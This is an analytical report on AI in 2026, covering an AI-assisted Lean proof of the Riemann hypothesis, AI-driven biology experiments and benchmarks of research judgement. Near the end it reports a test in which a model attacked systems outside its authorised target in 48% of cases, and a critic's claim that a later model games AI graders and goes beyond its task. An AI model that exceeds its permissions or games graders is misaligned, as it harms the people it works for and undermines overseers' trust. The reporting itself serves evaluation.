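The argument builds on a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. His method uses polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point. For example, (x − 1)² is zero twice at x = 1. Differentiating the polynomial confirms this, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

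Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on who did what. Alpöge had the two of them combine two very different ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, then guided the work to the corresponding case of the real problem. This led them to try chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each link imitating one repeated zero. Claude suggested that for a sum over the primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or about a million for a sum up to a trillion. Alpöge thought this suggestion would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved.

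*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the finished proof into three steps:

1. Show that a certain weighted sum over primes stays below a limit throughout some very long ranges of numbers, however far out one looks.
2. Show that a zero with real part above ½ would push the sum over that limit somewhere in those ranges, so there is no such zero.
3. Use the fact that the zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line at ½. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

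Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released no paper, only 175,187 files of Lean code containing about 17 million lines. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the people who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, expressed "full confidence" in the proof. They had answered each of Buzzard's questions. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

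Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, so an error could have got through only if all of them had a bug that allowed it. Two of these kernels come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound. Andrew Sutherland of MIT lists the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is too long for a person to read in practice, but one independent kernel checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

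According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), two days after the announcement some slower checks were still running and nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from start to finish.

### Trying to read the proof

According to Jay (2026), in the Chinese technology report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, volunteers first tried to shorten the code by deleting whatever the final theorems didn't use. That removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers found that the final argument made up just 6.6% of the code. The rest developed the tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain.

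On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. They also made an edition of about 300,000 lines with explanations for human readers. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the shorter edition passed six kernels.

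Nobody has yet turned either edition into a complete proof that a mathematician can read. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft with the help of three AI systems, but it depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves out a key arithmetic bound. Both drafts make the easier parts readable but leave gaps in the hardest parts.

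Estimates of the proof's length in ordinary mathematical writing are unreliable. Alpöge's note mentioned more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that number a joke and that the real length was about 60,000. Jay used the larger figure to estimate that the 76,000-line version would fill about 1,300 pages. The same calculation with the smaller figure gives about 310 pages. The true length may well be higher, because short code packs more into each line, but specialists could work through a proof of a few hundred or even a few thousand pages.

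### Who gets the credit?

Alpöge's proof is evidence of what an expert can do with an AI, not of what the AI can do alone. According to *Quanta Magazine*, as summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over months, while most of the 377 results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage (2026) can't tell how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill in using AI and how much reflects better models and more computing power. To find out, someone would have to test how far the same model gets with other mathematicians and on its own.

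A paper on minimum spanning trees, posted three days later, leaves less doubt about where the ideas came from. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable needed to join two towns. In the paper, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades.

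According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. They contributed few of the ideas themselves, but they understood the result and verified, simplified and clarified the argument. Alpöge, by contrast, contributed important ideas to a proof that he did not fully understand.

### Is proof the whole of mathematics?

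AI has now done more than beat the best individual mathematician at proving theorems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes close to the highest standard, which is to outdo a whole field, because generations of specialists had tried to prove it and failed. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), published seven weeks before Alpöge's announcement, describes language models as solving hard problems "which humans could not".

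Many mathematicians think proof is only part of their job. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis's own second-favourite result takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. A machine given those preliminaries might prove it in seconds, but somebody had to see that they were worth setting up.

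Matt Baker points out in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians don't agree on whether the goal of mathematics is human understanding or new truths. The dispute became heated after Alpöge's announcement. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage disagreed, arguing that proving and understanding are now separate achievements. Throwing the proof away would have helped nobody, he argued, while releasing it lets other people start trying to understand it.

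Litt describes how mathematics could stall even with AI that is superhuman at it. Universities reward people for publishing papers and settling conjectures. Once both take little effort with AI, the easiest way to build a career would be to run a model on one conjecture after another and publish several papers a day without reading much of them. Mathematicians would stop discussing unfinished work, because anyone who heard the key idea could have a model finish the proof first. Several colleagues told Litt they had already stopped doing so. Computers could guarantee that the published theorems were true, but fewer people would know the ideas behind them, and it is unclear who would train the next generation.

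Litt offers this as a warning, not a prediction. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he blames the design of institutions and argues that people can still deepen their understanding if academic mathematics adapts. His story is most convincing about human understanding. It is less clear why mathematics itself would stall if, as he supposes, models also learn to build theories and choose their own questions, since they could then continue without people.

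AI helped to solve some of the hardest problems, which people had expected to require new theories and deep understanding. This is a reply to the argument that proof is only one part of mathematics. Either the models already have more of the other skills than their critics think, or the problems needed less of them than people supposed.

The code for the Riemann hypothesis gives some support to the second explanation. Most of it rebuilds theory people had already developed, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude could combine more of that theory than any one person knows. The same ability might achieve much less in a young field with little theory to combine. But the idea of a chain with √X links was new, so the proof was more than a search through old results.

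How much the missing skills matter also depends on what someone wants from a theorem. A mathematician who wants to know why the primes behave as they do gains little from 17 million lines of code, but a code-breaker can use an attack on a cipher without understanding why it works.

### The problems that AI did not solve

Companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely list the ones they fail on. OpenAI's October release had 377 results, which would be a success rate of about 75% if the models attempted 500 problems, but less than 2% if they attempted 20,000. Either rate would be remarkable, but they would imply very different levels of mathematical ability.

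The solved problems may also be the ones that happen to suit AI. Litt noticed that different companies' models kept solving the same problems. Three groups produced very similar proofs of one conjecture in probability almost simultaneously, and Anthropic repeated many of OpenAI's results. One would expect this if current models can all solve roughly the same problems and fail on most others.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that selection can't explain the Riemann hypothesis result, because people had named that problem in advance, more than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a solution around 2035. Mowshowitz adds that some of those forecasts were probably out of date, but he doesn't think an up-to-date one would have been anywhere near 2026.

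Yudkowsky's reply rules out the worst kind of selection, in which someone picks the target after seeing the result. It doesn't give a success rate, which requires a list of problems fixed beforehand. The Clay Mathematics Institute published a list of seven in 2000, with a million-dollar prize for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the start of 2026. By the end of November, people had announced solutions to two more with the help of AI, a third of those still open (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). The institute has not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize, because it wrote the rules before anyone expected an AI to help (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

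The list also includes P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Aaronson now considers it the most important problem left. Before the Riemann proof, traders on one prediction market gave P versus NP about a 5% chance of being solved before 2028. A few days after the proof, they gave it more than 50%, which Mowshowitz called an overreaction.

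## Experimental science and the limits set by the physical world

A computer can check a mathematician's proof, but a biologist with a new theory about a disease has to grow cells, treat them and wait for the results. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that even then, each test may be only partly informative.

A discovery in an experimental science takes roughly six steps: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, running it, interpreting the result and persuading other scientists. AI could be superhuman at some of these steps and poor at others.

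### AlphaFold

The best-known superhuman result in biology is the prediction of protein shapes. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can measure the shape, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, but this can take months or years for a single protein. Before that result, they had also tried for about fifty years to predict shapes from the amino acid sequence alone.

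In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a single protein's structure from its sequence. It was tested in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers give teams only the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, then compare the predictions with the measurements. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable with a laboratory measurement. *BrainPilot* (2026) describes the accuracy of such models as "near-experimental".

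The other entrants were research groups with their own software, so AlphaFold outdid a whole field at prediction. It did not beat the people who measure proteins on accuracy, because predictions were scored against their measurements, but it was far faster.

AlphaFold needed decades of other people's laboratory work. Biologists had been depositing protein structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and by 2020 it held about 170,000. Because AlphaFold learned from these measurements rather than from human guesses, it was not limited by how well people could guess. The CASP competition provided a clear score and a blind test, which made it hard for anyone to fool themselves about progress. Few other problems in biology have both this much data and such a clear test. For example, there is no comparable dataset of drugs that cure Alzheimer's disease.

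### Questions and hypotheses

Language models can work with much less data of this kind, because they draw on the scientific literature. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament ranks them on an Elo scale. The system then revises the best hypotheses and repeats the process. The hypotheses' ratings rose the longer the system ran, but AI also does the judging, so the ratings don't show that the hypotheses are true.

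The team therefore tested some of the system's suggestions in the laboratory. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, specialists picked five existing drugs from the system's top 30. Three worked against leukaemia cells in a dish, and all three already had some evidence behind them. The team then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer. Specialists picked three, and one, KIRA6, worked.

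That success was partial. KIRA6 reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar in the most sensitive type of leukaemia cell, and at 180 nanomolar in the non-cancerous comparison cells. But two other types of leukaemia cell required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough for them would have harmed the comparison cells first. Researchers had also studied KIRA6's target in this cancer before, though not with this drug.

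In another test, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. Scientists had already found, but not published, that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses. Co-Scientist ranked that explanation first after two days, but the scientists had chosen the question and knew that it had an interesting answer.

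Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the results of experiments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease as input: dry macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It reviewed about 550 papers, proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and listed 30 existing drugs to try. People tested five of its suggestions, then ten more that it proposed after analysing the first results. The best was ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma.

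People did all the bench work and wrote the instructions for analysing the data. They also had the cells absorb fluorescent beads instead of the material Robin had specified, which was harder to get. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease. But other researchers had suggested the same class of drugs for related eye diseases, and one paper Robin found had shown that a similar drug helps these cells clear debris. Robin's contribution was to connect existing findings. Nobody has yet shown that the drug helps patients with the disease.

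These cases suggest that AI can match experts at forming hypotheses from published work, and do it much faster. They don't show that its hypotheses are better than those of the best scientists. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, the mathematician says AI has made generating ideas almost effortless.

There is much less evidence about whether AI can choose the research question, because people chose it in all of these tests. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, however, reports that an AI at a Chalmers University of Technology laboratory in Sweden identifies promising questions about yeast, recommends experiments and revises its ideas after seeing the results. But people chose yeast as the subject, and Ross King, who leads the work, says scientists are still essential for setting priorities.

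### Designing and running the test

Compared with experts, AI seems weakest at deciding which experiment to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and gave AI agents only what the scientists had known at the time. It graded the agents' answers on 406 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of them. On average, agents met 47% of the criteria about identifying what something was, but only 21% of those about choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

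In one task, a compound that kills cells also triggered a strong early signal inside them, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. When the team told GPT-6 Astra to put first the experiment that could distinguish causation from correlation, its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. One-sentence hints reversed the main decision in all five tasks where the team tried them, so the model had the knowledge but did not apply it unprompted.

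The laboratory's choice was not necessarily the best one, and no other experts took the test, so nobody knows what a good biologist would score. Reilly and colleagues' company also sells data of this kind.

Agents do better when someone has already fixed the goal and listed the possible experiments. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) turns six published studies into games in which an agent requests measurements in batches. The agent can measure at most 11% of the options, and must find good designs and write a program that predicts how well untested ones would do. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 72% of its trials. On the hardest problem, about magnetic alloys, the ten AI systems combined succeeded in only 5 of 30 trials. Wen and Liu estimate that each problem would take an expert 8 to 12 hours, but they had no experts try.

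Some of the strongest laboratory results come from protein design, where specialised tools already exist and the test is standard. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. Claude ran the design software, and an automated laboratory at the company Adaptyv Bio tested the designs. Claude produced at least one working design for 14 of the 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs worked, or 27%, compared with a typical 10–15%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that some beat human experts' designs, but none of the 90 designs for one very smooth protein worked.

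OpenAI chose its laboratory problems with similar care. In *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times more efficient. For a later project in an automated laboratory, OpenAI picked a protein that glows green, because the glow gives a fast, clear signal. OpenAI's Joy Jiao told Scientific American that designing the best experiment has "no right answer" and is very hard to check. These projects show what AI can do in biology when its results can be checked almost automatically.

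*Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that robots can now run some experiments around the clock, though graduate students still have to fix problems remotely. In *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), an AI agent wrote working instructions for automated laboratories on the first attempt 97% of the time, but the laboratories were simulated. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a highly automated laboratory may handle only a narrow range of physical tasks. None of this shows that a robot can match a skilled technician in an ordinary laboratory.

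### Interpreting results and persuading others

AI compares most favorably with experts at interpreting data. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench has 99 questions about messy biological data, for example which gene an experimenter had switched off. According to the news site Tokenfeed, Claude matched the experts on most tasks and solved 30% of the problems that none of the experts could solve. But the people who wrote these questions already knew the answers, unlike scientists working at the edge of a field.

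The size of the effect in Robin's main result depended on choices such as which cells to count. Robin calculated that ripasudil increased the cells' clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same measurements found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses found that the drug worked. An experiment can also confirm that a result occurred without confirming the AI's explanation of why, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes.

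In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that AI did most of the work, but that the company's experts don't know what the enzyme system does. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the announcement has caused controversy.

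Persuading other scientists may become harder as AI produces more to read. Journals already report large numbers of AI-written submissions. Tao says scientists can usually agree on a single paper within a few years, but this doesn't work with a thousand new theories a day. He also points out that Darwin succeeded partly because he explained evolution so well. No experiment described here tests whether AI can persuade a scientific field better than an expert.

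### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. If a fraction f of the work goes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on reading, planning and analysis and 10 on growing cells. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9, which is about 9 times faster than before. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than 10 times faster, because growing the cells would still take 10 days. If growing the cells took up half of the original 100 days, AI could at most double the project's speed.

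Drug development has long stages that involve little thinking. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly gave these typical durations in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010):

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the chosen target | 1 |
| Improve it until it could be a drug | 3.5 |
| Test its safety in animals and cells | 1 |
| Phase I trial: safety in a few people | 1.5 |
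| Phase II trial: first evidence of benefit in patients | 2.5 |
| Phase III trial: benefit in a large group | 2.5 |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 |

If AI made the first two stages 100 times faster, the total would fall from 13.5 years to about 9, a speed-up of only 1.5 times. Insilico Medicine, for example, used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for its drug rentosertib, and had a candidate after about 18 months. But the project began in 2019, and the results of a 71-patient phase II trial appeared only in 2025.

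Amdahl's law limits how quickly one drug can reach patients, but not how many drugs succeed. Paul and colleagues estimate that about 12% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market, and that only about a third of those that enter phase II get through it. If AI chose targets well enough to double that share, twice as many drugs would reach the market from the same number entering trials, even if no trial ran any faster.

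### Amodei's estimate

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some questions lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
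- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts.
- Physical laws are absolute.

He still expects powerful AI, in the sense described at the start, to make biology at least ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or method, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have been made sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

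By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the original time. For a 13.5-year drug project, a tenfold speed-up would mean finishing in about 16 months. Amodei expects a drug to take only about a year, because he thinks AI will find drugs that work much better. Such drugs can be tested in smaller trials, because the number of patients needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients.

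Amodei's example is the COVID vaccines, which he says took nine months to approve. They were an unusually favourable case, because infections were so common that the trials produced results within months, and governments paid companies to start manufacturing before those results were in. A treatment to slow ageing would take much longer, as he accepts, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted its effect.

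### Can AI get around the limits?

Many biologists expect slower gains. Amodei sums up a common view as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more data or improve its quality. Tao thinks the bottleneck has moved from having ideas to checking them. He adds that a correct theory can look worse at first, as when Copernicus's model was less accurate than the older Earth-centred one.

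Amodei answers that sceptics imagine AI as a tool for analysing data, while he means a virtual biologist that also directs experiments and invents ways to measure things. AI has since directed some experiments, at Chalmers and elsewhere. But none of the results described here is a new method as important as CRISPR, and most of the evidence comes from cells or molecules, not patients.

Scientists would need fewer experiments if the experiments were better chosen. Typically, about one protein binder design in eight works. More than one in four of Claude's designs worked, so each success took about half as many tests, though the targets may not have been equally hard. The LabBench results are less encouraging because they concern open-ended choices. The hints suggest that better training or instructions could fix part of the problem.

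Simulation could replace some experiments. AlphaFold has already done this for many protein structures, but only because biologists had measured so many others first. One of Wen and Liu's six problems uses a computer model in place of recorded measurements, and they warn that such a model is only as reliable as the data behind it. No simulator can yet replace a clinical trial in showing whether a new drug will work in patients.

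Parallel laboratories help most when experiments don't depend on each other. Suppose each round of an experiment takes two weeks, and a laboratory that tests 10 designs per round needs ten rounds, or 20 weeks, to find a good one. A hundred laboratories testing 1,000 designs per round might need only three rounds, or six weeks, but even a million laboratories can't finish in less than two weeks. Amodei makes the same distinction for biology as a whole. He is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years, with huge numbers of projects running side by side, but very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year.

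## Whether strength in these fields carries over to judgement and other skills

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of building browser exploits, but met only 41% of the criteria in LabBench, a test of laboratory decisions. A model could become strong in a new field because developers apply the same training method there, or because skill transfers from another field. AlphaZero showed only that the same training method can work in more than one field.

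Developers can extend a training method only to fields where something can score each attempt, but the skills a model learns there could carry over to other fields. If practice at proofs and programs also taught a model which research is worth doing, the model could become superhuman at judgement tasks, which give no quick or clear feedback, before anyone found a way to score them.

### Evidence of transfer

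AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, but a single language model can work in many fields. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists leading results for that model in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and office work, plus 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Learning one field may have improved the model's performance in others, or OpenAI may simply have trained it on all of these fields without any of them helping the others.

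A skill that developers did not train for is better evidence that strength carries over. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working independently. The small models in *Absolute Zero* practised only on code and improved at mathematics. In both cases, though, the new skill was closely related to coding. Hacking, for example, involves reading a lot of code and writing exploits, which are programs.

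ARC-AGI-3 tests models on less familiar tasks, using small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and invented its own shorthand for writing down each game's rules. It scored 62.7% when the software around it let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when it could also reuse its earlier reasoning. The model can learn a new game quickly, but the median tester is a low standard, and a game still shows whether the player has won.

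AI models' skill is uneven even within mathematics. Early in 2026, Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models were better than he was at proving certain inequalities, where they could explore by writing code. In algebraic geometry, they mostly looked for the statement in the literature and added one or two steps. He thought they knew far more than a graduate student but could do less with that knowledge. He also called them weak at number theory, the field of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped to prove in November of that year. The models improved quickly, but Anthropic could have trained Claude on number theory directly, so it isn't clear that the improvement carried over from other fields.

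One of Epoch AI's measurements suggests that gains in some areas do not spread freely to others. Progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. Epoch AI notes that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that setup. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before models began to reason at length, so it could easily have missed a change.

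### What a capability index can hide

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and many people take this as a sign of general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index turns it into a single number. In simplified form, it assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI knows only the scores. A program adjusts every C, D and a until the formula reproduces those scores as closely as possible. Exam designers use similar formulas, which let them compare students who took different papers. A model with a capability of 2 would score 88% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and 27% on one with a difficulty of 3, if a is 1.

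Two very different models can get the same score on a capability index. Suppose an index combines ten benchmarks, all with a difficulty of 0. Nine test programming or mathematics, and the tenth tests judgement. One model scores 88% on all ten, while another scores 92% on the nine and 50% on the tenth. Both get a capability of about 2. Since benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can mark, an index usually has a lot of programming and mathematics and very little judgement. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's index, yet neither met the standard for employees when Hong tried them on Epoch AI's own work.

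The correlation between benchmarks is also weak evidence of transfer. Newer language models tend to have more computing power, more data and more training in every field, so their scores would rise together even if no skill helped any other. Similarly, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older. Measuring transfer requires training a model in one field and testing it in the others, as *Absolute Zero* did on a small scale.

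An index also can't show how far ahead one model is. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one degree Celsius always means the same amount of heating, whereas a step on a benchmark has no fixed size. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding would change the world, and later improvements would matter much less. Benchmarks can rank models fairly well, but they can't show whether progress is speeding up or how far judgement lags behind.

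### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November 2026 report included two tests of judgement that matter for AI research. In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

How much this result means depends on how many evaluations they scored, which the account omits. If they scored ten, a model that produced useful designs 26% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing none. If they scored a hundred, the same reasoning would put the success rate below about 3%. The account also includes a more hopeful result. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if a design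 can clear the bar without being useful to METR.

In the second test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from LMCA, a dataset that METR (2026) had used in September to evaluate Opus 5.5. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes LMCA, which covers subjects such as decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts in these subjects often disagree about the conclusion but can still judge whether a particular argument is good.

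According to Epoch AI, the set has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, and a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, so a model that rated every argument two points too high could still score 1. A correlation of 0 means the ratings are unrelated.

The experts gave 2,140 ratings, so at least 782 of the arguments, more than half, were rated by only one expert. A model's shortfall may therefore come partly from individual experts' quirks. But people trying to match another expert's ratings face the same problem, so it doesn't explain why models did worse than people.

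### TASTE

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from poor ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Groups of four researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

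Before the discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that they still felt strongly about afterwards. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

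That is about 55 pairs out of 92, where random guessing would get 46 on average. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was probably worse than the researchers and may have been no better than chance. It did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

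Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on TASTE, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. TASTE has too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but the scores show no sign that skill at other agent tasks had carried over to research judgement.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might help the models a lot. In LabBench, a one-sentence hint reversed several bad decisions.

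It is also possible that the models are right and the researchers wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. But a much better judge should still agree with decent experts most of the time. Suppose the experts pick the better proposal 80% of the time and a superhuman model does so 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. They would agree on 77% of pairs:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

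A model that agrees with experts only half the time is unlikely to have superhuman judgement, unless the experts are close to guessing.

*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* distinguishes choosing which problem to work on from choosing how to approach it. TASTE mostly tests the first skill and LabBench the second, and models were weak at both.

### Anything that can be tested

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind it should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted by Mowshowitz). The results in programming, hacking and mathematics fit this prediction well. The TASTE results don't contradict it, because nobody has a definite test for whether a research proposal is good.

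The claim becomes stronger if developers can turn parts of judgement into tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked something outside the authorised target in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, the next model, did so in none, according to OpenAI. Knowing when to stop seems to be part of judgement, and OpenAI was able to measure it.

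A test may still fail to measure what its designers care about. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He says it is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly and often goes beyond its task. This is one critic's assessment, based partly on users' complaints, but we would expect this behaviour if training had rewarded the model for satisfying imperfect graders.

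### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI can far surpass people in relatively few real tasks, because in many others people already perform close to the best possible level. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

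Both tasks have fairly clear tests, so here their view conflicts with a broad reading of Yudkowsky's. Forecasters are often scored by the square of the difference between their forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance p and someone forecasts q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

For an event with a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster would say 70% and get an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who says 60% would average 0.22. Only the 0.01 difference depends on skill, so in this case the perfect forecaster has hardly any advantage.

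But the amount of unavoidable error depends on what a forecaster can find out. If a forecaster learns from better research that the event is 95% likely, the best average score falls from 0.21 to below 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for events that depend on chance or on facts nobody can get.

In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predictions, had an error score of 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, compared with 0.101 for the best language model. The institute's trend line showed models matching superforecasters around November 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be consistent with progress flattening out after that point, but it would be weakened if models overtook superforecasters and their lead kept growing.

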